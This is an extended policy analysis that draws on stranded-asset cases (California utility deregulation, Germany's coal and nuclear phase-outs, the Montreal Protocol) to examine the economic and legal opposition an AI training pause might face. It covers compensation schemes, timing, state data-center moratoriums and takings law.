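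The states had to deal with the remaining costs. Synapse Energy's *Massachusetts Electric Utility Stranded Costs* estimated that full recovery in that state would cost up to $3,000 per residential customer, or about $1,500 in present value because customers would pay over time. It also warned that the payments would move income from consumers to utilities and out-of-state investors.

California's 1996 law froze retail electricity prices. Utilities could keep the difference between the frozen price and the cost of buying power, as a transition charge that paid off their old plants. If the frozen price included 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for power and the utility could buy it for 3 cents, the other 3 cents went toward stranded costs. But if the wholesale price rose to 15 cents, the utility lost 9 cents on every kilowatt-hour. Something like this happened in 2000, and the state's largest utility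 filed for bankruptcy the next year. The Congressional Budget Office's *Causes and Lessons of the California Electricity Crisis* (2001) attributes the crisis partly to the design of the state's plan.

Competition between power producers survived, and in 2002 the Supreme Court upheld federal control over the transmission lines. In 2001, California stopped letting most customers switch suppliers, which ended retail competition there. The compensation that utilities received in return for accepting the reform had helped to undermine it.

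### Germany's coal exit

Lignite, a soft brown coal, provided 24% of Germany's electricity in 2014. It is too bulky to move far, so the power plants stand beside the mines, and closing a plant usually strands the mine as well. RWE, the largest owner, therefore had more at stake than a company that bought its fuel from others.

In March 2015 Germany's economy ministry proposed a levy on carbon dioxide from older power plants. Industry, trade unions and politicians protested, and the ministry soon softened it. The miners' union then suggested paying companies to hold lignite plants in reserve. The governing parties agreed in July and promised about €1.6 billion for plants that would close after a few years on standby. Clean Energy Wire reports that the reserve would save 11 to 12.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020, compared with the 22 million Germany needed. The environmental group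 Germanwatch complained that two of the units owned by the utility RWE would have closed anyway because of their age.

A broader law in 2020 set 2038 as the last year for coal power and promised €2.6 billion to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG, the main lignite company in eastern Germany. The European Commission, which limits government subsidies to companies, approved RWE's payment in December 2023 and took longer to approve LEAG's. By then, RWE had agreed to leave coal in 2030, eight years early, so the payments did not keep its plants open.

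Some owners still wanted more compensation. In October 2023 AET, a Swiss utility, took Germany to international arbitration over its coal phase-out. *Gefährlicher Präzedenzfall*, by the Swiss campaign group Alliance Sud, warns that a victory for AET could encourage other coal companies to sue.

### Did investors expect the government to pay?

Share prices during the 2015 dispute can show when investors became worried. Sen and von Schickfus (2019), in *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors’ Expectations*, tracked the shares of RWE and E.ON, another utility with some lignite plants, as the proposal changed. They used the 90 trading days before each announcement to estimate how each share normally moved with the German market. They then added up the price movements that the market didn't explain over the five days around the announcement.

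RWE would have paid up to €20 for each tonne of carbon dioxide that its plants more than 20 years old emitted above a limit. This would have raised the running costs of 41% of its lignite capacity by about €28 per megawatt-hour, and one model predicted an 18% fall in its profits. In the same model, closing plants under the reserve would have cut profits by 5% without compensation, but raised them very slightly with it.

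| Stage in 2015 | Average unexplained change, RWE | Average unexplained change, E.ON |
|---|---|---|
| Levy proposed, March to May | +1.2% | +1.1% |
| Paid reserve proposed and agreed, May to July | −0.7% | −1.9% |
| Doubts about whether EU rules allowed the payments, July to September | −10.2% | −7.2% |

Only the changes in the last stage were statistically significant. Sen and von Schickfus concluded that investors had expected compensation from the start, so neither the levy nor the offer of payment changed their minds. Investors might instead have known about the levy in advance, but trading in electricity futures jumped when the news came out, which suggests it was a surprise. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a fall close to 18% after the levy announcement, though RWE could have lost 2% or 3%.

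The evidence that investors panicked when the payments were in doubt is weaker. Most of the fall in share prices came around September 14, when RWE lost 15% and E.ON 22%. E.ON had much less old lignite than RWE and no reserve payment to lose. In the same few days, the press reported that German power companies had set aside too little money to dismantle their nuclear plants. Nuclear power made up 28% of E.ON's capacity and 15% of RWE's, so the nuclear news fits the two falls better than doubts about the payments do.

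Sen and von Schickfus checked for this by looking at EnBW, a utility with nuclear plants but no old lignite, whose shares didn't react. But public bodies own nearly all of EnBW, so its shares rarely trade and may not reflect news quickly. RWE's shares fell 13.5% around August 14, but the company had just published disappointing earnings. After correcting for those, the fall was much smaller and only just statistically significant.

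Sen and von Schickfus estimate the loss at over 20%, or around €2 billion for RWE. That is more than the reserve would have paid all the companies together, and they attribute the difference to investors' fear that the levy would return. They call compensation "almost a self-fulfilling prophecy", because a government that has led investors to expect payment may have to pay to avoid a financial shock.

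### Germany's nuclear exit

A 2002 law capped the electricity each German reactor could still produce. The four owners, E.ON, RWE, EnBW and the Swedish state company Vattenfall, wanted to produce more, and in 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, the government reversed the extension, ordered eight reactors to stay shut and set closing dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022.

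The owners then went to court. In December 2016, Germany's constitutional court ruled that the exit was lawful, but that the state owed the owners some compensation for money they had invested because of the 2010 extension and for electricity promised in 2002 that they no longer had time to produce. In 2021 the government settled for about €2.4 billion, of which Vattenfall got €1.4 billion and RWE €880 million. Vattenfall dropped an arbitration claim for more than €4 billion. In a separate case about a tax on nuclear fuel, the owners won a larger sum in 2017, a refund of over €6 billion.

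Germany completed its nuclear exit in April 2023, when its last three reactors closed a few months late because Russia had cut gas supplies to Europe. The utilities had been strong enough to win an extension of their reactors' operating lives in 2010, but they could not defend it after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

### CFC makers and the Montreal Protocol

Scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Regulation could strand the factories that made CFCs and the refrigerators and air conditioners that used them. In 1980 American producers and users formed an alliance to oppose regulation. DuPont, the largest producer, insisted for years that the science was too uncertain to justify it.

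In 1986 DuPont and the alliance supported international limits on CFCs. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1988 DuPont promised to stop making them, and governments then tightened the treaty into a ban, which took effect in rich countries in 1996. Producers got several years to adjust, a rule that also bound their foreign rivals, and a market for substitute chemicals, which sold at much higher prices.

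DuPont could afford to support limits on CFCs after opposing them because CFCs brought in only a few percent of its sales and it expected to be a leader in substitutes, though these still needed development. It had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when the threat of regulation faded, and resumed it when the threat returned. Historians still debate how much profits, the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985, and fear of lawsuits influenced its decision.

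Every country eventually joined the protocol, and governments have strengthened it several times. In 2016 they agreed to cut back one family of substitutes because it warms the climate. By then, the producers again had newer chemicals to sell.

### Why a moderate policy may not last

In a fifth case, a government might announce a moderate carbon tax and then break its word. *All or nothing* (Kalkuhl, Steckel and Edenhofer, 2020) models this. The three researchers started from the fact that companies can't reverse an investment once they have made it, according to *Landowners play a decisive role in the success of climate policy* (2019), an announcement from MCC, the institute where they worked.

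As an invented example, suppose a power plant costs 100 to build and would earn 130 over its life after running costs. The government announces a tax that will take 20 of this. The company still expects to earn 110, so it builds. Once the plant is built, the government may not keep the tax at 20. If it wants revenue, it can raise the tax to nearly 130, because the company will run the plant as long as it covers its running costs. The government could also drop the tax if the company lobbies well.

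Investors who see this coming will not believe in the moderate tax. If they expect no tax, they build many plants, which the government then has a reason to protect. If they expect a very high tax, they build nothing, so the government can keep the high tax. The model therefore ends with either no tax or a tax so high that nobody invests in fossil fuels. Neither outcome strands any assets, because investors have guessed correctly.

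Which extreme results depends on the lobbying power of people who own land or fossil fuel deposits. Lobbying by energy companies and the government's need for revenue make no difference. One likely reason is that new companies can enter the energy business and compete away any gain, as in Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's model, while the supply of land is fixed. Landowners can gain from a high tax because wind farms, solar farms and energy crops push up rents, so they could help climate policy succeed.

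*Climate Policies, Investments, and the Role of Elections* (Hagen and Kollenbach, 2025) finds the same two extremes when investors know who will win future elections. When they don't, a surprise win by the party that wants the higher tax can strand some fossil fuel plants. Germany's coal exit fits neither extreme, because the government closed plants gradually and paid their owners.

If these models apply to AI, the American boom looks like the zero-tax outcome, in which companies built because they expected no pause. The 2026 election could then be a surprise that leaves some of them with stranded assets. The AI counterpart of land might be sites that already have a grid connection. Many landowners gain from a carbon tax, but the owners of these sites would lose from a training pause if it cut demand for computing. AI may therefore have no similar group to tip policy toward the strict extreme.

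### Who owns the loss in the end?

When an asset is stranded, the company that runs it may bear only part of the loss. Semieniuk, Holden and colleagues (2022), in *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies*, traced ownership of 43,439 oil and gas production sites through a network of 1.8 million companies. They estimated that if investors in 2022 began to believe the European Union's and East Asia's promises to reach net-zero emissions, instead of expecting climate policy to stay as it was, profits expected over the next 15 years would be worth $1.4 trillion less.

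| Where the loss lands | Share in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries |
|---|---|
| Countries where the oil and gas lie | 39.2% |
| Headquarters of the companies that own the fields | 51.7% |
| Those companies' corporate owners, including funds | 57.1% |
| Governments, shareholders and savers | 55.5% |

Companies headquartered in Britain would lose nine times as much as would be lost from oil and gas fields on British territory. Governments would bear about a third of the worldwide losses, largely through state-owned oil companies outside the OECD, and private individuals would bear more than half. At 239 companies, losses would exceed shareholders' equity by a total of $129 billion, exposing their lenders. Pension funds would bear $90 billion of the losses directly and probably much more through asset managers.

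Semieniuk and colleagues expect these owners to lobby for rescues, but they infer this from who owns the assets and didn't measure any lobbying. Rich countries could afford the rescues, since full compensation would cost most of these countries no more than 1% to 2% of a year's economic output. In the United States, the richest tenth of households would bear about 82% of the loss, but that equals only 0.4% of their wealth. Such a small average loss is a weak motive to lobby, though a few families and funds would lose far more.

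The study also covers only shares, so it can't show what would happen to companies' bonds and loans. Debt matters more for AI, given how much neoclouds and data center projects have borrowed. Workers and suppliers may also lose more than owners, because the study's lost revenue is about four times the lost profit, and much of that revenue would have paid wages and bills.

### What carries over to AI

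American utilities and German power companies won compensation partly because governments had made them promises. American regulators had approved the nuclear plants, and the German court gave weight to the 2010 extension. AI companies have a weaker claim because no regulator approved their spending or set their prices. The executive orders that sped up data center construction may help them argue that the government encouraged it, but that would not amount to a promise that training will stay legal.

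Investors don't seem to expect AI companies to be compensated, either. Chipmakers' shares fell sharply in September 2026 after an essay by a lab's chief executive, whereas RWE's barely moved after a ministry formally proposed a levy on its plants. Part of the difference is that chipmakers would lose orders, and governments rarely compensate companies for lost sales. The cases from other industries are a better guide to data center owners, but those owners' shares mostly rose the day chipmakers' fell, so their share prices are little evidence about compensation.

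#### Chips last for years and power plants for decades

Germany's 2020 coal law gave owners up to 18 years to close their plants. A chip bought today will probably be obsolete in six years, so a pause announced far enough in advance would strand very little of the equipment companies already own. But once a pause is close, the chips' short life makes delay far more valuable to an AI company than to a power company. A three-year delay saves about 8% of the working life of a power plant that lasts 40 years, but half the life of a server that lasts six. German nuclear companies waited ten years for their settlement. A data center owner that waited as long might get some money, but its chips would be worthless by then.

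An AI company would therefore have good reason to ask a court early to suspend the pause, rather than sue for damages later. The utilities, by contrast, could spend years arguing over compensation. von Dulong, Gard-Murray and colleagues, in *Climate Policy Shouldn't Ignore Asset Stranding*, describe owners' resistance as an obstacle to strict climate policy because so many fossil assets would have to close early. AI companies will replace much of their equipment within a few years anyway, so their opposition should depend more on whether they expect to keep buying it. The exceptions are buildings, grid connections and gas plants, whose owners are in much the same position as the utilities were.

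#### AI hardware can switch uses

A lignite plant can do little except burn lignite, but chips that trained models can also answer customers' questions. With enough customers, a training pause would cost chip owners less than the coal exit cost RWE. The chips could also switch back to training, though, so their owners could profit as soon as a pause ended. They would therefore have more reason to keep fighting than the owner of a demolished power plant. None of the four cases shows how owners behave under a temporary ban that leaves their equipment intact. The closest is the three-month closure of some German reactors that began in March 2011, but the government made it permanent before anyone could learn much from it.

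#### Few AI companies have a substitute to sell

An AI company's equivalent of DuPont's new chemicals would be a product that a pause made more valuable. Services that run existing models or test for safety might qualify, but neither is likely to match the growth that investors expect from better models. Meta and Amazon resemble DuPont in a different way, because they earn enough from other businesses to survive a ban on one product. Nvidia and labs such as OpenAI have little else to fall back on, so DuPont's change of position is a poor guide to what the companies most dependent on AI would do.

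## Could a pause be designed to weaken this opposition?

Germany paid coal companies as it closed their plants, and a government that wanted an AI pause could similarly offer to pay data center owners. It could also reduce their losses in advance by choosing what the pause covers and when it starts. Each of these options would either cost money or reduce safety, and most would give another group a reason to lobby.

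### What the pause covers

A training pause that leaves inference unrestricted does the least damage to hyperscalers and neoclouds. But it also lets the industry keep buying chips, and safety researchers worry about a "hardware overhang", in which labs come out of a pause with many spare machines and use them to train a much stronger model almost immediately.

McCluskey modeled computing growth of 40% to 80% a year. The table applies these rates to a two-year pause and to a training run that would have taken a lab 100 days when the pause began.

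| Yearly growth in computing | Computing after two years | Length of the same training run |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.96 times as much | 51 days |
| 60% | 2.56 times as much | 39 days |
| 80% | 3.24 times as much | 31 days |

If researchers also learned to train the same model with half the computing, these times would halve again.

Labs would have had those chips without a pause too, so the overhang alone wouldn't lead to a stronger model than they would have built anyway. The danger is that they would skip the models in between and miss the chance to discover problems while they were small. A law could let training resume in steps, for example by capping each run at twice the size of the largest one before it and requiring six months of testing between steps. Chip owners would lose little, since they could keep selling inference. Labs with the most chips would probably fight the cap.

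Allowing inference to continue also makes a training pause harder to enforce. Developers now do part of their training by running a model on huge numbers of problems and rewarding good answers, which can look much like serving customers. Inspectors would need to see what the machines were doing, and companies with large inference businesses would have reason to resist such inspections.

A limit on new chips would prevent most of the overhang, but chipmakers would bear the loss. Nvidia might campaign against the limit, while owners of existing clusters might defend it because it would spare them competition from newer chips. A limit on new buildings would do less to prevent an overhang, because owners could fill their existing halls with newer chips that do more work with the same electricity.

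Small exemptions can decide whether a restriction becomes law. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a moratorium on large data centers in April 2026. *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, published by her office, states that she would have signed it with an exemption for one $550 million project at a closed paper mill in Jay. The mill had provided an estimated 22% of the town's tax base, and construction of the data center had not begun. The developer had asked local people for letters of support that would make the veto easier to justify (O'Connor, 2026, *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills ‘cover’*). By June the project was on hold (LaFlamme, 2026, *Plan for $550M data center in Jay on hold, official says*), but Valigra (2026), in *Developer revives data center plan for old Maine paper mill*, reported new permit applications in November.

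New York's governor made more concessions. The legislature had passed a one-year moratorium on data centers of 20 megawatts or more. Her executive order set the threshold at 50 megawatts and dropped the legislature's rules on wages and renewable energy, according to Mondaq's *New York's Data Center Moratorium* (2026). It also spared projects whose applications for state environmental permits were already complete. Business groups still objected, Hughes and Chayes reported the next day in *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York* (2026), but the order took effect.

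### When it starts

An earlier pause would face opposition from fewer data-center owners, because companies would have built less. If the hyperscalers spend $1.2 trillion in 2027 and could not recover 57% of it, the share in the earlier example of a $10 billion campus, waiting a year would add about $680 billion to the capital at stake, minus the value older equipment loses in that time. But pausing early has drawbacks for safety. Researchers can learn little from weak models, as Amodei argued about 2023, and a pause that began too early could end before the dangerous models arrived.

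Early warning can also backfire. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn described this problem for fossil fuels in *The Green Paradox* (2012). Suppose an oil company can make $50 on a barrel today or $60 next year. At 10% interest, $50 today grows to only $55, so the company waits. If the government announces a $15 tax for next year, waiting will bring in only $45, so the company sells now. When many companies do this, today's price falls and people burn more oil. A climate policy that becomes stricter over time can therefore raise emissions in the short run.

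A construction moratorium with a future start date would create a similar incentive, even though computing isn't a fixed stock like oil. In the earlier example, a data center that cost 100 earned 13 a year during a moratorium. If the moratorium lasts, the data center is worth 130 to an investor who wants a 10% return. A company would therefore pay up to 30 extra for overtime and faster deliveries to finish before the moratorium starts.

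A start date for a training pause would instead give the same company less reason to order chips for training, since it could soon use them only for inference. But labs would hurry to finish their largest training run before that date, and that is the run the pause is meant to prevent.

#### What happened in Oregon

Such a rush seems to have happened in Oregon. In March 2026 the legislature passed a moratorium that would start on June 6, and the city of Hillsboro received 17 data center applications in the meantime. *Hillsboro residents push back on ‘data center explosion’* (Bartholomew, 2026) described companies as "apparently rushing" to beat the date.

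But this moratorium paused only a tax break, which frees new buildings and equipment from local property tax for three to five years. Companies could still build. According to the City of Hillsboro's *Data Centers* page, ten of the applications were for sites that companies had already bought for data centers, and seven were for data centers already operating. An application costs at most $50,000, and the tax break is worth nothing until the company invests. Companies were reserving a tax break for projects they might have built anyway.

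The applications may still lead to more construction. Opponents have sued to cancel them and claim, according to Philomath News, that one application by the technology company NTT covers five consecutive tax breaks and could exempt parts of its site from property tax until 2051. The city says it could not legally refuse valid applications before June 6. Oregon is therefore good evidence that companies move quickly when a deadline is close and filing is cheap, but weak evidence that they would spend billions of dollars early.

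A national tax deadline is a better test of whether companies would build early. Owners can deduct the whole cost of certain buildings at once if construction begins before 2029 and the building is in service by 2031. In the Washington Examiner's *Slowing data center construction signals the need for pro-growth reforms* (2026), two Heritage Foundation analysts say this "has created a race", but companies that doubt they can finish in time are slowing or cancelling projects. The analysts want Congress to remove the deadline, so they have reason to stress its harm. Still, a deadline would probably speed up only those projects that already had land, power and equipment.

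#### Acting without warning

A government can avoid a rush of applications by giving no notice. New York's order took effect the day the governor signed it, so nobody could respond by filing an application. In October, Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, told regulators to stop issuing air and water pollution permits for data centers until July 2027, which effectively paused most new ones. An Amazon executive complained that she had acted "abruptly", according to KLCC's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026).

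The surprise also gave the governor new opponents. OPB's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026) reported that rural leaders felt "blindsided". D'Attaray's *Oregon Governor’s New Order Pauses Fiber Broadband Projects* (2026) reported that an earlier order, which covered state land, led the transportation department to put 20 permit applications for fiber-optic cable on hold. Counties and internet companies might have accepted a rule that they had helped write.

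Congress can't easily surprise companies with a pause, because bills take months to pass. It could instead set a cutoff in the past, such as a limit based on the chips each company owned on the day the bill was introduced. Companies that had bought chips since then would call this unfair, but they couldn't raise their limits by rushing to buy more before the bill passed.

Investors may not believe the warnings. Axios' *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks* reported that many expected the backlash to fade after the midterm elections and thought other states would let them build. Investors who don't expect a limit won't rush to build before it takes effect, but they won't hold back either, so they will have more to lose when it comes.

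### Paying the owners

Suppose a pause would cost data center owners $300 billion, and the government offered to pay half. The bill would be $150 billion, or about $1,100 for each American household. If the government borrowed the money at 5%, it would pay $7.5 billion a year in interest.

Compensating owners for half their losses may not be enough to end their opposition. A company with a quarter of the total losses would still be $37.5 billion worse off, so a $1 billion campaign to end the pause would be worth the money even with a 5% chance of success. The government could require companies to drop their lawsuits in return for payment, but it probably couldn't require them to stop lobbying.

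A promise of payment could also encourage companies to build too much. For example, a campus might cost $10 billion and be worth $11.5 billion without a pause or $7 billion with one. If investors put the chance of a pause at 40%, the campus is worth $9.7 billion on average, so they don't build it. If the government promises to cover half the $4.5 billion loss, the average rises to $10.6 billion and they build it. If a pause then happened, taxpayers would owe $2.25 billion for a campus that would not exist without the promise. The government could reduce this problem by paying only for assets that companies owned before a date that had already passed when it made the promise.

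Voters might object to a $150 billion payment more than the companies would. House Democrats have already proposed a resolution against rescuing AI companies. In Hillsboro, tax breaks for data centers were worth $84 million this year, according to Willamette Week's *Opponents Sue to Block 17 Proposed Data Centers in Hillsboro* (2026), and the state's largest teachers' union joined the lawsuit against the latest batch. The payment would be nearly 1,800 times as large as those tax breaks.

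#### Buying out contracts

Instead of paying owners, the government could help AI labs buy their way out of their contracts. Suppose a lab owes a neocloud $4 billion a year for three years, and other customers would pay $2.5 billion a year for the same machines during a pause. The neocloud would lose $1.5 billion a year by releasing the lab, so $4.5 billion would fully compensate it for ending a $12 billion contract. If a pause freed many clusters at once, however, the neocloud might not find those other customers, and the buyout would cost more.

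Neoclouds and their lenders would gain a publicly funded customer, and would have reason to claim that nobody else wanted their machines. But the main beneficiary would be the lab whose training the government wanted to stop, and that would be hard to defend in an election.

#### Renting idle machines for safety research

The government could also rent idle machines and give safety researchers time on them. If a pause idled machines that had earned $60 billion a year, renting a third of them at half the old price would cost $10 billion a year, or $20 billion for a two-year pause. Taking those machines off the market would also support rental prices for the rest, which would help owners without government contracts.

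This use of the money fits the purpose of a pause, and when the pause ended, the government could reduce the overhang by returning the machines to the market gradually. But there may not be enough safety researchers to use so much computing well. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so the government would have to check that its tenants weren't training stronger models and calling it safety research. Universities and research groups would come to depend on the cheap computing, and cloud companies would want to keep a customer that always pays, so both would have reason to ask for the program to continue after the pause.

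### Could owners sue?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. A regulation can count as a taking even if the government never seizes anything. In *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), the owner of Grand Central Terminal sued because the city had refused to let it build an office tower above the station. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

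- how much money the rule cost the owner
- how far it upset expectations on which the owner had reasonably invested
- what kind of government action it was, since a physical seizure is more likely to be a taking than a general rule for the public good

The owner lost, partly because it could keep using the station as it always had. The Court also cited earlier cases in which owners had no right to compensation even though their land had lost 75% or more of its value.

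A data center owner would have a similar difficulty in a training pause, because it could still sell inference. A company that bought chips in 2028, after years of public debate about a pause, could not easily claim that it never expected one. Chips may have even less protection than land, because the Court said in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that owners of movable property should know that new rules might make it worthless. Owners would have a stronger case if a full halt left a building with no use, and the strongest if the government seized their chips.

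A pause would also be temporary. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* explains that courts judge temporary bans case by case, using the *Penn Central* test, under *Tahoe-Sierra*, a 2002 Supreme Court decision about building near Lake Tahoe. The bans in *Tahoe-Sierra* lasted 32 months, longer than most of the pauses under discussion, and the landowners lost.

Developers have begun using these arguments to challenge local moratoriums, but courts have settled little. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) described "a paucity of case law" in November.

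- **Hill County, Texas.** A company with rights to buy 800 acres claimed that a one-year moratorium had made them worthless, and sought $100 million, according to National Law Review's *Machines Fight Back* (2026). The county repealed the moratorium about a week later and the case ended, as Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums* reports, so the court never ruled on the taking.
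- **Tennessee.** A federal judge dismissed a developer's suit in October, partly because the developer had been inconsistent about what property it claimed to have lost (Monterose (2026), in *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*). The developer may be able to sue again.
- **Phoenix.** A developer wants more than $54 million because of new city rules on data centers. KJZZ's *Court* (2026) reports that its remaining claim relies on an Arizona law that makes state and local governments pay when land-use rules reduce property values, with exceptions for public health.

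The Hill County suit succeeded without a ruling, but it is a poor guide to how a national pause would fare in court. Its strongest argument was that Texas counties have no power to impose moratoriums, and Congress has far more power than a county. The federal government could also afford to defend a pause against a lawsuit. A federal takings claim normally leads to compensation, often years later, so it would not restart a training run.

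#### Broken contracts

The Constitution bars states, but not Congress, from passing laws that impair contracts. The federal government faces more legal risk when it breaks its own promises. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held it liable after Congress changed accounting rules that regulators had promised to savings banks. A government that might want a pause later should therefore avoid signing agreements that guarantee a lab's right to train.

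Private contracts would largely determine who pays for a pause. Some leases contain a change-of-law clause, which sets out what happens if a new law makes the lease more expensive or prevents one side from using what it paid for. If a lab rents a data center for $1 billion a year and a pause leaves it empty for three years, such a clause would help determine who bears the $3 billion in rent.

| What the lease says | Lab's cost ($ billion) | Landlord's loss ($ billion) |
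|---|---|---|
| The lab pays rent whatever happens | 3 | 0 |
| The two share the loss equally | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Rent stops while the law forbids the lab's use | 0 | 3 |
| The lab may leave for a fee of one year's rent | 1 | 2, unless it finds a new tenant |

A landlord that owes its lenders $700 million a year could not pay them from the rent under the third kind of lease.

Whether the pause covers inference also affects who bears the loss. A lease clause that stops the rent only when the law forbids all use of the building would not help a lab during a training-only pause, because the lab could still run inference there. Allowing inference would therefore reduce the total loss but leave the labs with a larger share of what remained. Compensation would also have to depend on the lease terms, because landlords whose tenants still owed rent would have lost nothing. Most leases are private, so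 officials would have to demand copies before paying.

### Companies that want growth

A fund for data center owners would pay nothing to Nvidia, or to a lab that rents all its chips. Even if Nvidia received the whole $150 billion, that would replace only about eight months of the operating profit it would lose if its revenue fell by two-thirds. The same sum would cover 2% of the market value that hyperscalers lose in McCluskey's model.

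If these companies lobby to protect their growth, compensating the owners of old assets would not reach the main opponents. Compensation for idle data centers would also do little for the investors who funded Leading the Future. It might strengthen the opposition if hyperscalers spent the money on a campaign to end the pause.

A pause doesn't have to satisfy every company, though. AP's *Nation’s first state moratorium on data centers vetoed by Maine’s governor* (2026) lists labor unions, electric utilities and chambers of commerce alongside technology companies among the opponents of state moratoriums. Unions want work and utilities want to recover their costs, so a government could satisfy them far more cheaply than it could satisfy Nvidia. Chipmakers and labs would then have to lobby without allies in every congressional district. Spending $150 billion this way seems better than dividing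 it among hyperscalers, which could absorb the loss.

The growth companies would probably care most about a fixed end date. It would reassure investors that the limits were temporary, although most of the loss would probably remain, based on McCluskey's figures. An end date could also do serious harm to safety. If researchers hadn't solved the safety problems by then, supporters of the pause would need a new law to extend it, and the industry could end the pause just by blocking that law.
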